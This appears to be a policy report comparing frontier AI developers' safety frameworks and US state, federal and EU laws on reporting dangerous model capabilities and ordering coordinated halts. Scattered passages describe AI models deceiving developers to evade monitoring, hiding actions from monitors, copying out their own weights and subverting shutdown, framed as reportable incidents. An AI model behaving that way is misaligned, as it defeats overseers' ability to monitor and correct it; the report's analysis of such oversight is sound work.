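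The Frontier Governance Framework provides for notifying the authorities about safety incidents. OpenAI investigates the incident, checks whether any law or voluntary commitment calls for a report, and if so sends one by the deadline. But a threshold finding need not involve an incident. If a test shows that a model can break into well-defended systems, nobody has yet been harmed, and the result goes into a model report with the rest of the risk assessment.

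The two documents also define serious harm differently. The Governance Framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A regulator that asked OpenAI to report any "severe" risk would need to specify which definition it meant.

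In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its voluntary Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. Those thresholds date largely from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. At the end of September the company was still working on a framework for the safety cases it prepares before major training runs, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

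By November OpenAI had described a more orderly process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine the conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both bodies belong to OpenAI, but this kind of process produces a decision at a known point, before a model goes into wider use, and a notification clause could easily be attached to that decision.

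OpenAI has in practice offered officials more than a notice. In August it announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in its model Astra, and said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). That access would let a government check the finding itself, but the decision applied to Astra alone, and OpenAI could decide differently about its next model.

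### The other developers

The broadest comparison of company policies is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, which tests AI models and introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. METR checked twelve developers' policies, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, for nine elements. All twelve have some form of accountability, meaning internal or external oversight. Notifying a government is not a separate element, so the comparison does not show which of these companies promise it, or whether they would relax their safeguards in response to a rival.

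METR found conditions for halting a model's release in nine policies and conditions for halting its development in eight. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have both, while Amazon and xAI have conditions only for halting release. Meta, for instance, commits to stopping development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. If Amazon or xAI found that a model was dangerous, it could withhold the model and keep training it without breaking its policy. These counts are becoming outdated because METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has replaced, and a framework that OpenAI is now rewriting.

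The definitions quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* would also make it hard for a regulator to compare notices from different companies. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice make a weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy used the online resources of 2023 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind compares expected harm with the harm expected in a world without generative AI. Because these baselines differ, two honest companies could test equally capable models and reach different conclusions.

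The table sets out the disclosure clauses of Anthropic and OpenAI. None of them places any duty on another developer.

| Policy | What sets off the disclosure | Who learns of it | How soon | How firm the promise is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, versions 2.1 and 2.2: main clause** | A model needs more than ASL-2 safeguards | A "relevant" US government body | No deadline | "Will" |
| **Anthropic, versions 2.1 and 2.2: footnote** | Anthropic trains or uses a model without releasing it publicly | A "relevant" US government body | No deadline | "Likely" |
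| **Anthropic, version 3.4** | The regular reporting date, a major release, or greater risks of sabotage or automated research from an internal model | The public | Every 3–6 months, on release, or within 30 days | "Will", with redactions |
| **OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2** | A major release | The public | No deadline | "Will", with redactions |
| **OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework** | An incident that calls for a report | The appropriate authorities | The required deadline | As firm as the law or commitment behind it |

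### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Under an industry-wide trigger, one developer's dangerous model is a reason for the others to become more careful, but Anthropic and OpenAI have each reserved the right to relax their own precautions in response to such a model.

Anthropic made a similar promise in a footnote to versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its policy. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It reasoned that its models would add little to the existing danger. If it did lower them, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

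OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a stricter clause. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, so expecting this to happen is not enough. It may then adjust its own safeguards if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, if it says publicly that it is doing so, and if it stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to prove it. Suppose that OpenAI's safeguards block 95 per cent of dangerous requests and the rival's block 60 per cent (invented figures). The last condition would allow OpenAI to go down to 61 per cent. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

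Companies usually know little about each other's safeguards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on OpenAI's recent proposals, says that the company put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing training without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. A careless trigger would undermine the confirmation requirement, because a regulator that told OpenAI about a rival's dangerous and poorly protected model would give OpenAI the evidence it needs to relax its own protections. This would not matter if the alert came with a binding order, but it could make things worse if the alert came only with a request to pause, as in one reading of Alaga and Schuett's legal scheme.

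The shared standards that Altman and Brockman propose would remove the reason for such a clause, provided that every developer kept to them.

### Anthropic's collective-action argument

In February 2026, Anthropic made the footnote's reasoning the basis of its policy. The level of catastrophic risk depends on all developers together. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, so the world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

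This claim is stronger than the one in the two-developer game, where pausing alone hurt the company that paused but still reduced the expected accident loss from 15 to 8. On Anthropic's account, the loss could rise above 15 if the paused company's research had been making everybody's models safer, or if its customers moved to a more dangerous product. Anthropic does not estimate either effect. Any developer that believes it is more responsible than its rivals, as most probably do, could also use this argument to justify continuing on safety grounds.

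The policy did change, but less than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic describes its old commitments as applying whatever other developers did, although the footnote made an exception if a specific rival had passed a threshold unsafely or was about to. Since February, Anthropic has been able to decline to act alone without any such event.

Anthropic distinguishes what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two are close for the lowest weapons threshold, where Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously. They differ most for automated AI research. Anthropic thinks a developer at that threshold should make a strong argument that neither attackers backed by a leading state nor its own staff, including the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its model. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security research, logging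 and analysing all critical development work, and systematic tests of how its models behave. It says that it cannot guarantee, acting alone, how safe such advanced AI would be.

Anthropic thinks the industry-wide recommendations would probably be best put into effect by outside bodies with authority over all relevant developers. These bodies would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. A regulator with an industry-wide trigger would fit this description, though Anthropic does not propose that one developer's failure should stop the rest.

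If Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because others already pose similar risks, its report must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if this reasoning is important to the decision. In 2025 the company promised to invest significantly in making the case to the US government, whereas it now promises to describe whatever efforts it made.

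### The three scenarios of Appendix A

In an appendix to its current policy, Anthropic says what it will do in three situations that depend on its competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold.

If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has one, unless it comes to believe it no longer has a significant lead. Because leads at the frontier are short, this commitment might lapse quickly or never apply.

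Anthropic commits to matching or exceeding its competitors' overall level of protection, and to delaying its own work until it can, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. The commitment does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make such an argument.

The last scenario applies when any competitor has found a significantly better way to reduce a risk. If Anthropic could adopt that method at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the competitor, but it will not necessarily delay anything.

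The three scenarios leave out the situation for which people propose a trigger, in which Anthropic makes a dangerous finding while a less careful rival is close behind. Anthropic then has no lead it can give up by pausing, and its competitors are not all safe. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing even outside the three scenarios, but it does not commit to anything in this case.

A regulator could change which scenario applies. The second scenario depends on evidence about competitors that Anthropic admits it will often lack. An agency could supply that evidence by inspecting every frontier developer and certifying their safeguards, and Anthropic would then have to match those safeguards or delay. But the agency would first have to make the careless developer safe or make it stop, which Anthropic's policy cannot do.

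### How far a trigger could rely on these clauses

The clauses could supply the report that sets off a trigger. Early notice would help even a regulator with no power to act on it, because the regulator could start its own tests. But the company that writes a clause can also remove it. Anthropic's board approves changes to its safety policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic used to promise to publish a new version before the changes took effect, but it may now publish on the day they do. It issued seven versions between March 2025 and July 2026, and during that time it removed the clause on notifying the government.

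OpenAI's procedure gives outsiders no more warning. Its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on changes to the Preparedness Framework and the company's leadership decides, though the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to the Governance Framework, with its reasons, within 30 days of the update, so a regulator might read about a weaker promise a month after it took effect.

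A company can also change what it has to report by changing a threshold, without touching the notification clause. In February 2026, Anthropic set its higher weapons threshold at AI that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In May, it lowered the required damage to a level comparable to that of COVID-19, but required that the AI be able to stand in for scarce world-class specialists, which is a harder test to meet. In July, it clarified that AI could speed up research dramatically without crossing the automated-research threshold if other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall rate steady. Both changes may be justified, but a regulatory trigger tied to Anthropic's own thresholds would have changed with them.

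Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI has to halt further development if a model reaches a Critical threshold, until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI decides whether the model has reached the threshold, and it can end the halt by specifying those safeguards. In the same framework, OpenAI predicted that it would update the document before any of its models reached a Critical threshold, and the August 2026 rewrite began when Astra came close.

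A legislature building on these policies could keep their more useful parts, such as Anthropic's old rule that a danger it cannot rule out counts as a finding, and its newer 30-day limit. The legislature would have to name the agency that receives the report, extend the duty to models that never leave the company, and either write the thresholds into law or let the agency set them.

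## What the law already requires developers to report, and what follows from a report

The law now requires some reports that used to depend on a company's own policy. California has required frontier developers to report certain events since January 2026, New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027, and the European Union also has rules. These laws require two kinds of report. In an incident report, a developer tells an authority that something has gone wrong. In a capability report, it describes what a model can do or how dangerous it thinks the model is, even if nothing has happened yet. A threshold finding belongs in a capability report, but the short deadlines in these laws mostly apply to incident reports.

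### California's Senate Bill 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. In the first, someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that make up the model), causing death or injury. In the second, the developer loses control of the model, with the same result. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion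 in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The fourth kind, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count.

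Two other duties cover capability reports, and both apply only to large developers. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new frontier model.

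If a developer with the 45-day lead from the earlier example made its finding the day after sending a quarterly summary, it would inform the state about 45 days after its rival had also reached the threshold. If findings are equally likely on any day of the quarter, the average reporting delay is about 45 days, equal to the entire lead.

All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million, face a penalty for not reporting. The maximum is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

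The Office must review the incident reports it receives. It may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and from 2027 it must produce an annual summary that does not identify the companies. The law does not give the Office the power to stop a developer from training, using or releasing a model, and it does not provide for alerting other developers.

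The law provides one indirect way to enforce a halt. A large developer must publish a safety framework that includes its capability thresholds, and must comply with it. If the developer promised in the framework to pause at a threshold and then carried on, the attorney general could seek a penalty. A notification clause like Anthropic's old one would be enforceable in the same way. But the developer writes the framework itself and can remove such a promise as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

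### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As amended, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word but gives developers less time to report one. They have 72 hours to inform a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Under the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it cannot gain time by delaying a formal decision.

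The New York office may share both incident reports and the quarterly summaries of internal risk with other government bodies. California's provision on sharing reports does not mention the summaries. If a federal agency had the power to halt a model, New York could send that agency the information it needed.

The office can also make rules and may consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It might use this power to require a report within 72 hours of any threshold finding, which would give New York prompt capability reports without a new statute. A developer could challenge such a rule in court as going beyond the act. The power covers reporting and publication, so it would not support a halt.

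Illinois's governor signed a similar law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers must report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. The maximum penalty in New York and Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

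Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls compulsory independent audits the most notable addition to the template the three states share. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the transparency rules, including by following its own framework. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the state receives a redacted copy of the report within 30 days after the developer receives it. An audit could reveal that a company had broken a promise to pause, but perhaps only a year later, and the auditor cannot order anyone to stop.

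New York and Illinois each forbid large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and need not mention what the model can do. Although the requirement resembles a licence, neither act allows the regulator to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

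### A dangerous model that has harmed nobody

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but nobody has tried to make one. This is a clear threshold finding, but it is not a critical safety incident under California, New York or Illinois law, because no catastrophic risk has materialized and nobody has died. The same applies to a model that can break into well-defended computers, as long as it has done so only in a closed test.

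A finding of deception is more likely to be reportable. If a model hides its actions from the company's monitors during ordinary work, or during a test of something else, the developer must report it if the behaviour demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody was harmed. The developer decides whether the behaviour meets that standard, which leaves room for argument. There is no duty to report deception found in a test designed to see whether the model would deceive, however alarming the result.

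An attack on a real company, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, would count if it led to death, injury or damage on the scale of a catastrophic risk. Otherwise, it would count only under the clause on deception, and that would depend on whether the agents had deceived their developer or simply found a way past its controls.

The biological finding might still reach the state in a quarterly summary, but those summaries cover risks from internal use. A model that is dangerous mainly in the hands of outsiders does not clearly pose such a risk while it stays inside the company, unless somebody steals it. The developer has to publish its assessment if it releases the model, but if it decides the model is too dangerous to release, it may not have to report the danger to anyone, even if a rival is about to train a model with the same ability. Anthropic's current policy has a similar gap.

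Employees could fill part of this gap. In California and Illinois, a developer may not punish staff responsible for managing catastrophic risks for telling the attorney general or a federal authority that such a risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. The staff need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but they can report it before any incident occurs. New York's act has no such protection.

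These gaps fit poorly with the lawmakers' stated purpose. The California Legislature found that incident reports would enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if dangerous capabilities emerged. The corresponding passage in the New York act mentions only monitoring, which is closer to what all three laws achieve.

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission take a dangerous model off the market, a power the three American states lack. This power applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, whose effects could spread widely and seriously harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

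Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the requirement of "high-impact capabilities", or after the developer learns that it will. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. The notice is a capability report and may be due before training ends. But it shows only that the model is among the most advanced, and the developer must send it whether or not a test has found that the model could help make a weapon.

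Article 55 separately requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A dangerous test result that leads to none of these is not a serious incident here either.

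Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter gives signatories two days to file a first report after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days after a serious cybersecurity breach, ten after a death and 15 after other serious harm. The five-day deadline applies to cyberattacks that involve the model and to theft of its weights, including when the model copies itself out. A signatory would probably have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face within five days.

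Under the Code, a signatory also gives the AI Office a fuller capability report by the time it places a model on the European market. The report sets out the model's capabilities, the results of its risk tests and why the signatory considers the remaining risk acceptable, and it would have to include the biological finding. The signatory promises not to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model whose risks it judges unacceptable. As in California, the full report is due at release, so a developer that keeps the model off the market may never have to write one.

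The Commission can also act without a report from the developer. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The Commission can then demand documents and test the model itself. Under Article 93, it can request that the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model.

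If a developer does not comply with the Commission's request, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It therefore matters less here than in Alaga and Schuett's legal scheme that the measure is only a "request". The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

Suppose developer A reports a dangerous ability and developer B has an equally capable model. If A's finding gave the panel reason to suspect the same risk in B's model, the panel could send an alert about that model as well. The Commission could then investigate B, but it would still have to justify any restriction on the basis of B's own model. Even then, a restriction would affect only the model's availability on the European market, and B could continue to train its successor.

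| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who receives an incident report** | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **Usual deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
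| **Capability reports before release** | Summaries of risk from internal use, usually quarterly | Summaries of risk from internal use, usually quarterly | Summaries of risk from internal use, usually quarterly | Notice within two weeks that a model is among the most capable |
| **Maximum penalty for failing to report** | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
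| **Power to block the reported model for its danger** | None | None | None | Restriction, withdrawal or recall from the EU market |
| **Power to restrict a rival because of the report** | None | None | None | None, though the report may prompt an investigation |

### What the US government can require

The federal government briefly had a rule that would have covered the biological finding. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defence, to require reports from developers of the largest models. They had to describe their training plans and security, and share the results of red-team tests, in which experts try to bring out dangerous behaviour. These included tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons or software attacks. Developers had to report the results even if nobody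 had suffered harm, but the order created no power to halt a model. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

In June 2026 Trump ordered a new process through which developers can show their models to the government before release. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes the process as voluntary, so a developer that finds something dangerous in its own tests can choose whether to share the model with the government.

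The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not change this. Trump and the heads of six AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord is a single page on which the companies agree to four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor or evaluator, and has a board committee oversee the arrangement.

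Under the accord, a threshold finding would pass from the company's engineers to its board committee and could stop there. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. The companies agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and one developer could use these meetings to warn the others, but the accord's four layers do not require it to. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord adds no regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding".

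Trump has since announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about the beginning of February 2027.

### Bills that would block or ban models

The most far-reaching federal proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal department had set rules and begun to review models. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

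*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would have the new department monitor frontier systems at every stage, making it much less dependent on companies' reports. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

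The first pause would remove the first-mover penalty among American developers. But it would begin when the bill became law, whether or not anyone had found anything dangerous. The sponsors do not propose another pause for all developers if the department later discovers a dangerous ability in one company's model.

The bill has little chance of passing soon. The Los Angeles Times judged in September that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Common Dreams reported that Casar was still urging its adoption at the end of November. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

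Amodei's five principles, still only an outline, include a power to block individual models. By contrast, a draft bill that AI companies produced in October would override certain state AI laws and prevent the government from blocking a dangerous model unless the model posed imminent catastrophic harm, according to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a critic of the draft whom Common Dreams cites. Bullock adds that it is the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted.

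A word like "imminent" could make a threshold finding almost useless as grounds for an order, because a test may show that a model could help make a weapon long before anybody tries to use it that way. A trigger is meant to take effect before then. If the draft also overrode the state reporting laws, the government would lose some of the reports it now receives.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to any system that judges models one at a time. According to Common Dreams' summary of their essay, nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future, so companies could use official approval to justify continuing dangerously. Their argument supports stopping all developers without waiting for a finding. It is a weaker objection to a trigger than to case-by-case approval, because a regulator would need only one positive finding to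 stop all comparable models, whereas an approval system has to judge every model correctly. A trigger would still fail if the tests missed the danger in every model.

### The missing legal link

None of these laws allows one developer to be restricted because of another developer's report. That would require a provision that makes a confirmed finding about one model sufficient legal grounds for an order to the developers of comparable models, even if the regulator has not yet proved that each of those models is also dangerous.

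The European Union would need the smallest change, because the Commission can already investigate models and restrict their sale. Legislators could allow the Commission to suspend comparable models temporarily while the AI Office tested them. They would also have to require developers to report a threshold finding as soon as they make one. If legislators wanted a full halt, they would have to extend the Commission's power to training and internal use.

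In the United States, a legislature would also have to create the power to order a halt. The federal government can sometimes stop one company's models without a new AI law, as the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models showed. New York is closest to requiring prompt capability reports, since its office might be able to do so by rule. The office would then learn of the danger within days but would have no power to stop the developer that reported it or anyone else.

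## How a regulator would check a finding and order the halt

A statute that let one confirmed finding stop every comparable model would also have to specify who confirms the finding, how quickly and on what evidence. Alaga and Schuett's legal version of coordinated pausing has an auditor investigate and a regulator decide, but it sets no deadlines or standard of proof. The table lists the main options. Its time limits are illustrative and do not appear in any law.

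| Step | Standard of proof | Deadline | Right to be heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intake** | A complete report, or a complete and plausible one | 24 hours | The reporting developer answers questions |
| **Freeze** | A credible report, or reasonable suspicion after a first look | Immediate; lapses after 14 or 30 days | Within days of the start |
| **Replication** | A second team repeats the result, or cannot rule it out | 14 to 30 days | The reporting developer comments on the test |
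| **Ruling on similar models** | The ability is likely in them, or tests find it in each one | 5 days on paper; weeks with tests | Every developer that the order might bind |
| **Halt order** | Adequate evidence, more likely than not, or clear and convincing | 2 days after the ruling | Before the order, or promptly after it in an emergency |
| **Review** | The regulator justifies the order again, or a developer disproves its basis | Appeal decided in 14 days; renewal every 30 | A full hearing before a different authority |
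| **Resumption** | The developer proves safety, or the regulator proves continuing danger | 14 days from the application | The applicant, and perhaps its rivals |

### Intake and the freeze

When reporting a finding, the developer identifies the exact version of the model and hands over the test, the raw results and a description of the tools the testers used. A signed statement, with a penalty for lying, would discourage reports meant to hold back competitors. *AI Vetting*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, suggests also penalising a company that fails to submit a model if officials later judge that it should have.

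The regulator has to record when the review period starts. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) found that the voluntary federal review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had no defined start, no stated grounds for an extension and no rule for what happened when time ran out.

A freeze keeps the danger from growing while someone checks the report. Freezing only the reporting developer would subject it to the first-mover penalty for two to four weeks for reporting honestly, while freezing every developer would stop the industry on the basis of a single unchecked test. A narrower freeze seems better, in which every developer holds off on steps that are hard to undo, such as publishing a model's weights or putting a more capable model to work on AI research, but continues existing training runs.

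The US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 in effect imposed a freeze without a procedure. The government's letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, so the company switched both models off for everybody. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic also said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Without such information, a company can't correct the fault or show that there isn't one.

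The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) quotes. De Mooy counts 19 days of shutdown. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce between the company and the administration, a description that does not fit a ruling.

The time available for the check depends on how close the rivals are. Suppose again that the nearest one is 45 days behind. If intake takes one day, replication 14, the ruling five and the order two, the halt begins on day 22, when the rival is still 23 days from the threshold. The June 2026 executive order on voluntary review provides for government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. If replication took that long, the halt would begin on day 38, seven days before the rival would reach the threshold.

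### Repeating the test

The second team needs to test the same model as the developer. Alaga and Schuett point out that the version of GPT-4 that outside testers examined differed from the one OpenAI released. They suggest comparing hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the two versions' weights, or comparing the versions' answers to a secret set of questions.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The regulator could then call on an evaluator who already knows the model. But rivals would have to stop because of work by an evaluator they had no part in choosing. The regulator could instead appoint several teams. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes something similar for estimating risk. It would place a panel of outside assessors inside the companies and take a weighted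 average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company.

Replication works best when the developer has demonstrated an ability, because the second team either gets the model to do the same thing or doesn't. It works less well when the developer has only failed to rule the ability out, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking skills. A second team that also fails to settle the question confirms only that the answer is uncertain. The regulator would have to specify in advance how many attempts, with what tools and expertise, are enough to rule an ability out. Otherwise a second team will confirm almost every finding of this kind.

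Some checks take longer than 14 days. To learn whether a model helps amateurs with laboratory work, testers have to recruit amateurs and watch them work. Examining the model's internal workings to find out why it failed is also slow, and Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that it was not yet practical during a pause.

### False alarms

Suppose that six developers each run ten dangerous-capability tests a year on models that are in fact harmless, and that each test has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly showing a dangerous ability. With n developers, k tests each and a false-positive rate of a, the chance of at least one false trigger in a year is

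1 − (1 − a)^(nk) = 1 − 0.98^60 ≈ 70 per cent.

If replication wrongly confirms one false alarm in ten, the effective false-alarm rate falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and the chance of at least one mistaken halt in a year falls to 1 − 0.998^60, or about 11 per cent. The industry would then have a mistaken halt roughly once in eight years, instead of more than once a year.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which they probably aren't. If all six developers used the same ten tests, and a faulty test went wrong on every model or on none, there would be only ten independent chances of error a year. The chance of a false trigger would then be 1 − 0.98^10, about 18 per cent. But a second team using the same faulty test would confirm the error every time. Under the original formula, if the second team confirmed half the false alarms, the chance of a false trigger would rise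 from 11 per cent to 45 per cent. Replication therefore needs a different test, and preferably different people.

Replication also rejects some true findings. Suppose, using invented figures, that two of the 60 tests each year involve a dangerous model, that the first test detects the danger 90 per cent of the time, and that replication confirms 80 per cent of true findings. The first round then produces 1.8 true findings and 1.16 false ones a year, so a finding has a 61 per cent chance of being correct, slightly below the two-in-three chance that made a joint pause worthwhile in the two-developer game. After replication, 1.44 true findings and 0.12 false ones remain, and the chance rises to about 93 per cent, but 0.36 true findings a year, or one in five, have been rejected.

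Whether replication is worthwhile depends on the size of the danger. Suppose a halt causes each developer a loss of 10, as in the game, and an unhalted danger causes a loss of L. Replication avoids about 1.04 false halts a year, which prevents a loss of 10.4. It also prevents 0.36 true halts, each of which would have avoided a net loss of L − 10. The gain and loss from replication are equal when L is about 39. With the game's loss of 15, replication is clearly worthwhile. If L were 100 because it included harm to the public, cancelling the halt whenever replication failed would do more harm than good. For the worst dangers, a failed replication should lead to a third test with the freeze still in place.

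The same numbers are a reason to keep the freeze narrow, since it begins before anyone has filtered out the false alarms. With 1.2 false alarms a year, each developer would lose about 17 days annually if every freeze were a full 14-day stop for everyone. That is more than the roughly 11 days a year each would lose to mistaken 90-day halts, at 0.12 a year.

Anthropic postponed the main phase of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and Lotz quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial". A mistaken 90-day halt would last about twice as long, although the covered developers would stay in the same order relative to one another. Alaga and Schuett mention that a false alarm may also make people take later warnings less seriously.

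### Is it one model or all of them?

A regulator that confirms A's model is dangerous learns little about B's if the two companies measure danger differently. Their policies already use different baselines, and *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) finds that they also differ in how much of a threat a model must enable before the company acts. According to the paper, Meta's framework calls for safeguards only when a model has every ability a given threat requires, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic may act when it has some of them. If an attack needs four abilities and both models have three, one company may report a finding and the other may not.

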